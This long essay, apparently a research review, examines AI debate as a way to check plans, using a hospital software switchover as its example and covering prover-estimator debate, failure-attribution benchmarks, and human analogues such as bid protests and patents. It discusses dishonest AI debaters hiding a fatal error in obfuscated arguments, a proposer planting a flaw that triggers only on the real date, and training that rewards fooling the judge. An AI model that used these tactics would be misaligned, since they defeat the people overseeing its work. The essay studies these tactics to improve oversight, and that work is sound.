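This remedy depends on whether the judge can check a claimed flaw. If the judge can't, a debater arguing for the old system can attack a sound plan as easily as a flawed one.

### When the plan changes during the debate

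Bob's remark about the expedited passport could count as a defence of his answer or as a change to it. His answer was only "Bali", so he is free to add the detail. If he had submitted a full itinerary with an ordinary passport application, switching to the faster service would change his plan. Debate's rule against switching answers would then count against him, even though the traveller would welcome the change.

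The rule exists because a liar who can keep changing its answer is harder to catch, as the digit experiment showed. But every new answer in that experiment was wrong, whereas a revised plan may be right. The fall from 88.9% to 74.4% therefore measures the harm from letting a liar avoid criticism, but does not measure the benefit of honestly revising a plan.

Management could get most of both benefits by holding the plans fixed during each debate and allowing revisions only between debates. Suppose B's proposer shows that plan A drops old allergy notes. A's proposer would lose that round, add a read-only screen for the notes, and defend the new version in the next one. Management should record each objection so that it can easily spot a revision that brings back an old flaw. The extra rounds take time, and a rival may still not want to help improve a competing plan.

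### Chance and the judge's values

Debate works best when the judge could in principle see the fact in dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. When the hospital chooses a plan, the most important events haven't happened yet.

Suppose A's proposer describes the switchover weekend in twenty steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going as described. No single step looks doubtful, but the chance that all twenty go as described is 12%. Irving and colleagues worry about this problem in debates about any process that involves chance, because a dishonest debater can choose a lucky outcome for every step. The opponent can answer with an equally plausible story in which the weekend goes badly, but a dishonest opponent can do the same to a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

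The debaters could argue about probabilities instead. Irving and colleagues suggest making them state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it was overconfident. B's proposer might give a 40% chance that tired nurses will go back to paper, and A's proposer could challenge that figure with results from other hospitals. Management still could not check the figure directly, but it would have a definite claim to examine.

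Plans can also be hard to compare because the choice depends on values. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it, but not one who uses this excuse for every question. Bob could defeat the excuse by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. In the hospital, plan A concentrates the risk to patients in one weekend, while plan B makes the staff run two systems for a year. A debate can establish the size of each burden, but management has to decide how much each one matters.

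### Facts the judge has no time to hear

Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which the judge has limited patience. In their *feature debates*, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer depends on some of them. The debaters know every fact, and each reveals *N* of them. They tell the truth, because the judge could check one fact and punish a lie. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to mention.

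Debate leads to the truth when either debater can reveal every fact the answer depends on without the other's help. If the answer depends on even one more fact than that, the result can be completely wrong, which is worrying for plans that depend on hundreds.

Suppose a version of plan A is sound only if ten conditions hold, each with an independent probability of 90%, and management has time for three facts from each side. If all ten conditions hold, A's debater can prove three of them. The chance that the other seven hold is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Management needs more than 50% to adopt the plan, so it rejects a sound plan even if B's debater tells no lies and presents only irrelevant facts. If a condition had failed, B's debater could have won by proving that one fact. Short debates can thus favour whoever attacks a complicated plan.

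A judge that took the silence of B's debater into account would do better here, because that debater knows every fact and would have mentioned any condition that failed.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that has an equally obscure solution. For example, if the judge had stopped listening right after the passport objection, Alaska would have won. Some objections take several facts to answer, which uses up even more of the honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Management could test this cheaply by running the same debate in both orders with separate AI judges.

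Debate works somewhat better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like a list of pros and cons. Each fact then multiplies the odds, and each debater presents its strongest facts first. The judge's error depends on the difference between the evidence each side has left out. Suppose the odds that plan A is better start even. Plan A has one great advantage, which multiplies the odds by 64, and ten small drawbacks, each of which halves them.

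| Facts from each side | Odds that plan A is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 6 | Even | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 16 | 6% |

A short debate favours a plan with one impressive advantage over one with many modest advantages. Even if management hears only true and relevant facts against the second plan, it stops before hearing all of that plan's merits.

Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. B's debater could say that plan A has ten drawbacks, each of which halves the odds, and A's debater would attack whichever claim looked weakest. The method works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. Tired nurses and missing allergy notes might be tolerable separately but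 dangerous together, and a debate about one drawback at a time could miss that. Later protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), can handle claims that rest on many judgments, provided the conclusion isn't too sensitive to single errors.

### Does "which plan is better?" have an answer?

A defender of debate can reply that the contrast between plans and answers is exaggerated, because the question "Which of these two plans is better?" also has an answer, even if nobody knows it. Kovařík and Carey take this view, and their examples include choosing a restaurant and deciding which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. For the restaurant, they suggest measuring how far an answer is from the truth by how dissatisfied the diner would be at the restaurant it names.

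For the hospital, the better plan is the one management would prefer if it understood both plans and all the available evidence. This gives an honest debater a correct answer to argue for, even though chance affects the results, because a plan can be the better bet and still turn out badly.

The reply is convincing but incomplete. If both plans are worse than the old system, the hospital still loses by adopting the better one, so management also has to compare the winner with the old system.

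The answer may also depend on the debate. If management hasn't yet decided how much hardship for staff it would accept to reduce the risk to patients, a moving speech about exhausted nurses could change its priorities as well as its beliefs. Two debates with different emphases might then lead to opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. Management could reduce this problem by writing down its priorities before it hears the debaters.

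Even when a right answer exists, the judge has to recognise it. How often debate helps with that is a question for experiments.

### Experiments on questions with known answers

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people from New York University, many of them competitive debaters, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges answered 84% of the questions correctly after debates and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

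Debate seems to help a judge more when the debaters can see text that the judge can't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges under that condition. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found that when the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The hospital's case is probably closer to the second study, since management can read both plans, though a proposer may have run tests that management hasn't seen.

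More recent experiments measured judges' beliefs before and after debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after each procedure.

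| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | |

Debate helped people in both experiments, while consultancy didn't. But each question in the 2026 experiment had two options, so a final score of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Groups of people did better when the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, and their score rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is encouraging for a hospital run by a committee. The AI judges' results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped, though the drop was just short of statistical significance, and no method of combining several AI judges significantly improved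 their accuracy.

Consultancy is also a rather weak baseline, because people don't usually consult an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic comparison. Its 192 participants knew that the AI system was right most of the time, and the system's accuracy was 75%. Before talking to it, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy when the system's own answer was wrong. A manager who assumes that a leading AI system knows best might also benefit from reading opposing arguments, mainly when the system has made a mistake.

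Elasky and colleagues help explain why results vary so much. In the three pairings of models where their critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither condition held and debate had no clear effect. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions make sense for the hospital too. A rival that understands hospital software no better than management has little to add, and even a good warning is of little use if nobody checks it.

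Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges could test a claimed error in a program or puzzle directly, so this may be only weak evidence against the long exchanges in the founding paper. Rebuttals may matter more when an objection has a hidden answer, as in the passport problem.

### Debates without an answer key

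Training debaters doesn't require an answer key. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to their mathematics problems only to measure the results. Debate training closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

A hospital could therefore train proposers on debates about plans, but it would struggle to tell whether the training had worked. In the mathematics experiment, the accuracy of the solver trained without a critic peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. Researchers could use an answer key to stop training at the peak. A hospital without one would see only the rising reward, and might keep training a proposer that was getting better at fooling the judge. Solvers trained with a critic stayed near their peak for longer, which may matter more for plans than the small gain in accuracy.

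*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment to a debate about plans. Four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion before a weaker AI judge. The researchers first recorded which side each model favoured, then described a judge likely to disagree and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, but rarely switched without a description of the judge.

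Such switching isn't always bad in a debate about plans. A proposer should recommend Bali to someone who likes heat, and a hospital plan should reflect management's priorities. But proposers may also defer to management's mistakes, such as a false belief that the old records export properly.

In the debates, the judge had instructions to be objective. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing of models, which is a bad sign by Kovařík and Carey's test. The judge also chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. That could mean it applied stable values consistently, or that it favoured that side from the start and the arguments hardly mattered. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy. Models were more persuasive when defending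 the side they had originally favoured, which gives some support to the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage, but a proposer can sincerely believe in a bad plan.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict doesn't determine which true things the judge hears. A debater can therefore win honestly while choosing arguments that also serve some other aim.

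Researchers could build a partial answer key for plans. Ebadian and colleagues' altered research proposals already come in pairs that differ by one damaging flaw, so the better one is known. An experimenter could assign one debater to each version and measure how often the judge picks the sound one, with and without debate. Two plans, unlike two opposite answers, can both be sound or both be flawed, so the experimenter should add pairs of each kind and let the judge reject both plans.

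## What if a long plan's flaw is spread over many steps?

Suppose A's proposer divides the weekend switch into 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of working. If the plan needs every step and the steps fail independently, the whole plan has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of working. If success is worth +10 to the hospital and failure −10, plan A is worth −1.1 on average, so management should keep the old system.

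B's proposer can't show this by attacking a single step. If it objects to step 17, A's proposer can truthfully reply that step 17 is 98% safe, and can say the same of each of the other 39. Even if the technicians made step 17 completely reliable, the plan's chance of working would rise only from 44.6% to 45.5%. A flaw spread over many steps that each look fine alone is called a *diffuse flaw*.

### Small risks, clashes and a fault nobody can find

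Each of the 40 steps may carry a real 2% risk of failure. A critic then has no faulty step to find, however hard it looks. The plan's author has to remove steps or add safeguards. If the technicians could notice each failure and retry the step once with the same chance of success, the plan would work 98% of the time.

Steps that work on their own can also clash with each other. One step might lock the old system so that nobody changes a record during copying, while another relies on pharmacists entering the night's prescriptions in that system. A forty-step plan has 780 pairs of steps, and if each pair has a one in a thousand chance of clashing, the plan has only a 46% chance of having no clashes. A clash is hard to find but easy to confirm once a critic names both steps, so a rival has much the same reason to report it as any other checkable flaw.

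A harder case is a single fatal step that nobody can locate. Suppose a trial run garbles some patients' records, and neither proposer can work out which of the 40 steps caused it. Each step then has a 1 in 40 chance of being the faulty one, so an honest critic has to rate each one 97.5% safe. The critic would give the same ratings to a plan whose steps each had a small, independent risk, even though the plan with the hidden fault is certain to fail.

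The chance that each step is safe therefore doesn't determine the chance that the whole plan works. If each step is 98% safe, the plan's chance of working can range from 20%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 98%, if all the steps always fail together. The 45% figure assumes that failures are independent.

### Arguments with an error that neither side can find

Debate researchers found the same problem in arguments. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. The researchers called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*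 and had no fix for it.

The debater picks a claim related to the answer it has to defend. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the claim supports the answer, then defends each of these points in the same way.

For example, a debater defending a false conclusion can pick a statement S that nobody present can settle, then assert that S is true and that S implies the conclusion. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether S is true can't tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, and only one of the resulting parts will be false. After five rounds there are 32 parts, each with a 3% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024, each with a 0.1% chance.

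In the earlier debate about counting prime numbers, Bob could expose a wrong total by pointing to the half that contained the error, but when a plan's flaw is spread over many steps, he doesn't know which half to choose.

In both a flawed long argument and a sound one attacked by a dishonest debater, the judge sees one debater call the argument trustworthy and the other say it is wrong somewhere. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also right. If one step in 1,024 is false, the judge would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

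An honest debater could try to explain why somebody would have noticed an error in its argument if there were one. This may sometimes work, but experts often trust a conclusion because of experience they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. The hospital's head of computing might have seen enough switchovers to know that plan A will fail, without being able to name the step where it goes wrong.

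Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, though they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

A proposer might produce plans like this without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards plans that survive a rival's criticism, it may favour long plans whose flaws are hard to locate.

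### Estimating the error instead of finding it

*Prover-estimator debate* is a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. Its designers published the first version in June 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected one. It works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
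2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. The judge's system works out what these new figures imply for the whole question. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
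5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the question for the next round.
6. Once a part is simple enough, a human judges it directly, and Alice gains or loses by how far off Bob's probability was.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones. In the hospital example, Alice would be the proposer of plan A, Bob would be the proposer of plan B, and the question would be whether plan A is sound.

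Suppose one of plan A's 40 steps is fatal and neither proposer knows which. Bob can consistently give the plan no chance of working and each step a 39/40 chance of being sound. Alice picks a step and says Bob's figure for it is too low. She gains 1/40 if the step is sound, which happens 39 times out of 40, and loses 39/40 if it is the fatal one. On average she gains nothing, so Bob can defeat the plan without finding its flaw.

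Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to little more than the opening reward she earns on questions she answers correctly. His probabilities don't have to be right, as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth on average. The reply takes more computing than Alice's strategy, but not vastly more if each split has only a few parts. If Alice split the plan into 40 parts at once, Bob would have to consider about a trillion combinations, so she would have to split it in stages.

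An honest Alice can guarantee a positive reward against any Bob if she knows the right answer to every part and her argument meets a condition called stability. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever Alice does, she will answer almost all questions correctly. The proof is about average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict on a particular plan. It is also about questions that already have an answer, so it applies better to a plan with a hidden fatal step than to one whose steps fail by chance.

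But if A's proposer planted the fatal step and knows where it is, it can always pick a sound step and gain 1/40. The proof deals with this by letting Bob draw on Alice's abilities in his estimates. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, Irving explains that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for instance because they are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning. He expects the protocol to fail if Alice is much stronger or very different. This requirement conflicts with the earlier reasons for choosing rivals from different developers, which were to make collusion harder and shared blind spots rarer.

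### What happens to a sound plan that needs every step

Now suppose all 40 steps of plan A are sound. B's proposer could still claim that the plan has no chance of working and that each step has a 39/40 chance of being sound. When A's proposer picks a step and the technicians confirm that it is sound, B's proposer is off by only 1/40 on that step, even though it was completely wrong about the plan.

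The stability condition rules out arguments that allow this trick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. A small ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The table applies this to plans with 40 sound steps.

| When the plan fails | ρ | Largest possible doubt about the plan if each step is 2% doubtful | Doubt about each step needed to write the plan off |
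|---|---|---|---|
| If any step fails | 40 | 80% | 2.5% |
| If two or more steps fail | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| If ten or more steps fail | 4 | 8% | 25% |

To dismiss a plan that survives nine failures, B's proposer would have to claim that every step had a 25% chance of being wrong, and checking any step would reveal a large error in that estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small for scientific and legal conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is again 4.

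The protocol rejects sound plans whose arguments are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from plans with a hidden flaw. Rejecting both kinds is safer than adopting both, and may be worthwhile when a flawed plan would lose the hospital 50. But if most useful plans need nearly all their steps, management would rarely adopt anything.

Beth Barnes praised the 2025 version's technical work but said it didn't solve the examples that had revealed the problem. She pointed out that its stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected version defines stability differently and fixes an error in the main theorem, but it still helps little with a 40-step plan that needs every step. A's proposer could keep ρ down to 2 by repeatedly splitting the plan in half, but this would take six rounds. Training would then need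 on the order of 2⁶ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal, so it would be simpler to check all 40 steps.

A proposer that expects this kind of scrutiny has a reason to write more stable plans. For instance, A's proposer might keep the old system readable for a month so that several steps could fail without harming patients. Nobody yet knows how often real plans can be made stable in this way.

The first attempt to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover split claims into barely related parts, and the estimator hovered around 50%. Much stronger models might well manage both roles. Guan and Hou also kept the debates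 short and didn't test hidden flaws, so their results are stronger evidence about how hard the training is than about whether the protocol can deal with obfuscation.

### How little a judge has to read

If a rival can find the faulty step, the judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits, or yes-or-no facts, a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In the paper's method, Alice writes out a whole calculation with the result of every step, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named and checks its result against its two inputs.

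For a calculation with *m* simple steps, the judge needs to inspect log₂*m* + 3 bits. For 40 steps, that is nine bits, six to identify the step and three to check it. For a question that depends on a million bits of information, the judge needs to inspect only about 20. No method can do much better when every bit of the input matters, and letting the judge choose at random what to inspect barely helps.

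These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. The paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had realistic limits. If one of plan A's 40 steps is fatal and B's proposer can't say which, management would have to check about 20 steps on average instead of one. If the plan instead has a small risk in each of its 40 steps, B's proposer can't identify any single step as the wrong one.

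### How well AI systems locate a faulty step

The most relevant evidence comes from records of AI agents that failed at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

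Newer models do considerably better. The table shows how often they named the right step in tests from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026).

| Model | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
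| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |

Random guessing would find the right step in a 29-step log about 3% of the time, so these models do far better than chance. They still pick the wrong step in most of the long logs, and those logs are shorter than plan A. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of those logs, so a rival might be able to identify the faulty part of a plan when it can't identify the step.

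Better search methods also help. *FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depend on which others, and it found the right step in 46.0% of short logs and 29.1% of long ones. The best model without this method in the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%.

A model may also hold information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. On the long logs, the classifiers picked the right step 18% to 29% of the time, while the models' own answers were right at most 18% of the time. A developer might one day use this method to check whether a proposer that reported no flaw had in fact noticed one. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, so they may have learned where errors usually occur as well as what an error looks like.

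The position of errors can badly distort these scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time. Many failures in that set are omissions, which have no obvious location. An AI judge's accuracy rose when the researchers told it that the decisive step was the point where the agent gave up, so some low scores reflect disagreement about which step counts as decisive.

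*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduced another benchmark, in which each record can contain several errors. Its 148 records contain 841 errors. In 2025, the best model scored 11% on naming both the location and the type of an error.

How the critic reads the record greatly affects how accurately it flags errors. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read whole records, and only 29% of the places it flagged in research tasks and 7% in software tasks contained a marked error. When the same model examined each piece of a record separately within the researchers' system, the figures were 82% and 86%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which develops evaluation tools. Their percentages don't measure how many errors the system missed.

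Reading piece by piece can also miss flaws that are spread over many steps. In one example, an agent had to find figures in a video but invented them instead. Examining single pieces exposed the invented figures and a formatting error, but not the poor searching or the repeated wasted effort, which were visible only across the whole run. A critic of plan A should therefore read it both piece by piece and as a whole.

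A critic of a plan has a harder job than these tests suggest, because the runs in Who&When had already failed and the models had been told so. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that software can often detect that a run failed, but locating the decisive error takes costly experts. Before the weekend switch, nobody knows whether the plan contains an error.

### When a rival says the whole plan will probably fail

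A rival that can't name a faulty step can still make an aggregate claim, such as "plan A fails more often than not". Under the simple prize, whether this helps the rival depends on its own plan. Suppose plan B has 20 necessary steps, each 98% safe, so it works 67% of the time and is worth +3.4. If B's proposer persuades management to combine the risks of all the steps, plan B wins for certain. If plan B also has 40 such steps, the same argument leads management to reject both plans, so B's proposer will keep quiet, as it would about a shared flaw. Competition therefore encourages this argument only when one plan is shorter or sturdier than the other, though it also gives proposers a reason to write shorter or sturdier plans.

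A rival can claim that any long plan, even a sound one, has a flaw spread over many steps, so management needs a way to test the claim.

It could start by making both proposers state a probability for each step and for the whole plan. If A's proposer says that each step is 98% safe and the plan is 90% safe, management can see that the figures don't fit unless failures tend to occur together. A's proposer would then have to say which steps fail together and why, and management may be able to check that. Otherwise the argument is about the step figures, where small differences matter a lot:

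| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 40 work | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 45% | −1.1 |
| 99% | 67% | +3.4 |
| 99.5% | 82% | +6.4 |
| 99.9% | 96% | +9.2 |

The plan is worth adopting if each step is more than about 98.3% safe. Hardly anyone can judge a single step that precisely. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their debates, where a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point to favour the honest side.

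They also warn against rewarding whichever debater's figure looks better once the outcome is known. If a step has a 98% chance of working and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest figure looks better 98% of the time. They recommend a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the usual logarithmic rule, the debater who says 99.99% gains 0.02 points on its honest opponent each time a step works and loses 5.3 when one fails. On average, it falls behind by about 0.09 points per step. Management would need results from many steps before the scores were informative, but a hospital group that runs similar projects every year could collect them.

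Management can also rehearse the whole plan on a test copy of the software without knowing where it might fail. If plan A fails more often than not, its chance of passing five independent rehearsals is less than 1 in 32, so five passes would be strong evidence against the rival's claim. One failure would prove little, since even a plan that works 90% of the time fails occasionally, but it would give the technicians a record to search. Rehearsals can reveal clashes and hidden fatal steps as well as accumulated risks.

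A rehearsal can miss flaws because it differs from the real weekend. Invented patients don't exhaust the nurses, and a proposer could plant a flaw that takes effect only on the real date. Management could reduce both problems by running the one-ward trial suggested earlier and keeping the old system ready in case the switch fails.

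## Do rivals in human institutions expose each other's flaws?

Governments, patent offices and courts have long relied on competitors to report each other's faults. Their records show what people and firms do when a lot of money depends on speaking up, but can't show how an AI proposer would behave. To expose a fault, a competitor needs enough access to find it, a way to prove it to somebody neutral, and something to gain from proving it. Attack advertising in politics and commerce is a poorer guide, because the audience usually has to decide before anyone neutral has checked the claims.

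### Losing bidders for government contracts

A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency that works for Congress and has no stake in which bidder wins. GAO asks whether the buying agency followed the law and the rules it had announced for the competition. If the agency did not, GAO recommends a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again. GAO (2025) gives these figures for fiscal years ending in September:

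| Year | Cases filed | Protests decided on the merits | Upheld | Share upheld | Share that brought some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The law firm Covington explains in *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report* (2025) that bid protesters can get relief from a GAO ruling or from an agency that voluntarily corrects itself. GAO upheld only about 3% of the cases it closed in 2025, so nearly all the relief came from agencies that corrected themselves before a ruling.

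It's hard to tell from these rates how often protesters are right. Agencies probably concede the strongest protests, which leaves weaker ones for GAO to decide, so 14% is likely too low. But agencies don't have to give a reason for conceding, and some may do so to avoid delay, so 52% may be too high. According to Morrison Foerster's *Deciphering the GAO's Bid Protest Statistics for FY 2022*, GAO also counts docket numbers rather than contracts, and one contract can produce many. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* attributes the high rate in 2023 to a single procurement. There is also no count of the bad awards that no rival challenged.

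GAO most often upheld protests in 2025 because an agency had been unreasonable in evaluating the technical side of bids, evaluating cost or price, or rejecting a bid. These are mistakes by the agency judging the bids rather than flaws in the winner's plan. This is partly because GAO reviews agencies, not bidders, and partly because a losing bidder sees little of the winning proposal. Its outside lawyers can often read the proposal under a protective order, but they can't show it to the bidder's engineers, who would be best placed to find a technical flaw.

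A losing bidder can expose a flaw in the winner's bid. In a case the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided in December 2024, the Air Force was buying portable satellite terminals that had to track satellites automatically and hold an Army certification. The Air Force had told a prospective bidder that the terminals needed the certification when bids were due. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal with tracking for $300 million. iGov Technologies offered a certified terminal for $180 million, but it lacked the tracking and would need to be certified again after iGov added it. The Air Force chose iGov. ATP protested to GAO, which agreed that iGov's terminal did not meet the requirement. The Air Force did not dispute this.

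ATP also had a lot to gain, because it was the only bidder with a fully certified terminal and would probably have won the contract in a new evaluation. But the Air Force refused to evaluate the bids again. iGov had already been working for several months, because ATP had protested too late to suspend the work automatically. ATP's terminal also cost $120 million more and had fewer of the optional features the Air Force wanted. Agencies rarely refuse like this. It was the only refusal in fiscal 2025, and GAO reported in November 2026 that there were none in fiscal 2026.

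The Air Force evidently didn't mind waiting for the certification, so ATP had arguably exposed a broken rule rather than a flaw in iGov's plan. Breaking the rule still did some harm, because ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known certification could wait. Hospital management should therefore tell proposers which requirements really matter before they write their plans, and hear objections before anyone starts work.

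Management can let each AI proposer read the other's whole plan, which is much better access than losing bidders have. If the proposers belong to different companies, management may need to keep the plans inside its own systems to protect trade secrets. It could also borrow the idea of a bid protest. If an AI judge misreads plan A, A's proposer has the knowledge and the motive to point this out, so management could let it appeal to a human manager by naming the misread passage.

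### Competitors who leave doubtful patents alone

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but patent offices sometimes grant patents on things that were not new. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that the US patent office could reasonably leave many of these mistakes undiscovered and let the courts deal with bad patents. Competitors seem well placed to expose such patents, because patents are public, an earlier publication can prove that an idea is old, and a competitor no longer has to pay royalties if the patent is invalidated.

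Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges disagreed with Lemley in *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (2004) and concluded that patents often create "a grave imbalance of incentives" between the owner and a potential challenger (quoted in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004). A challenger pays for the case alone, but a win frees every competitor from the patent. The owner stands to lose all its royalties, so it has reason to spend far more than the challenger.

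Suppose ten competitors would each pay 10 in royalties over the life of a patent, and a court case that costs 8 has a 50% chance of cancelling it. The case would save the competitors a combined 50 on average, but the one that brings it would save only 5, so none of them sues. Their incentive is even weaker if they can pass the royalties on to customers. If they recover 80% of the royalties through higher prices, each would save only 2 without the patent, and the expected saving from suing falls to 1.

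Schankerman and Schuett (2018) likewise describe court challenges to doubtful patents as costly and risky. As a remedy, Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) propose that when a defendant wins with an argument that also helps others, those others should pay a fair share of the defendant's costs. Another remedy is a cheap review by the patent office. *Improving U.S. Patent Quality* discusses such reviews as a way for outsiders to supply information that examiners lack, and *Benefits and Costs of an Opposition Process* takes the European system as a model. Congress created procedures of this kind in 2011. The table applies the remedies to the example, assuming that a review costs 3 and is as likely to succeed as a court case.

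| Arrangement | Challenger's expected saving | Challenger's expected cost | Does it challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | 5 | 8 | No |
| Court case, with all ten sharing the cost if it succeeds | 5 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Cheap review | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Cheap review, when firms pass on 80% of royalties | 1 | 3 | No |

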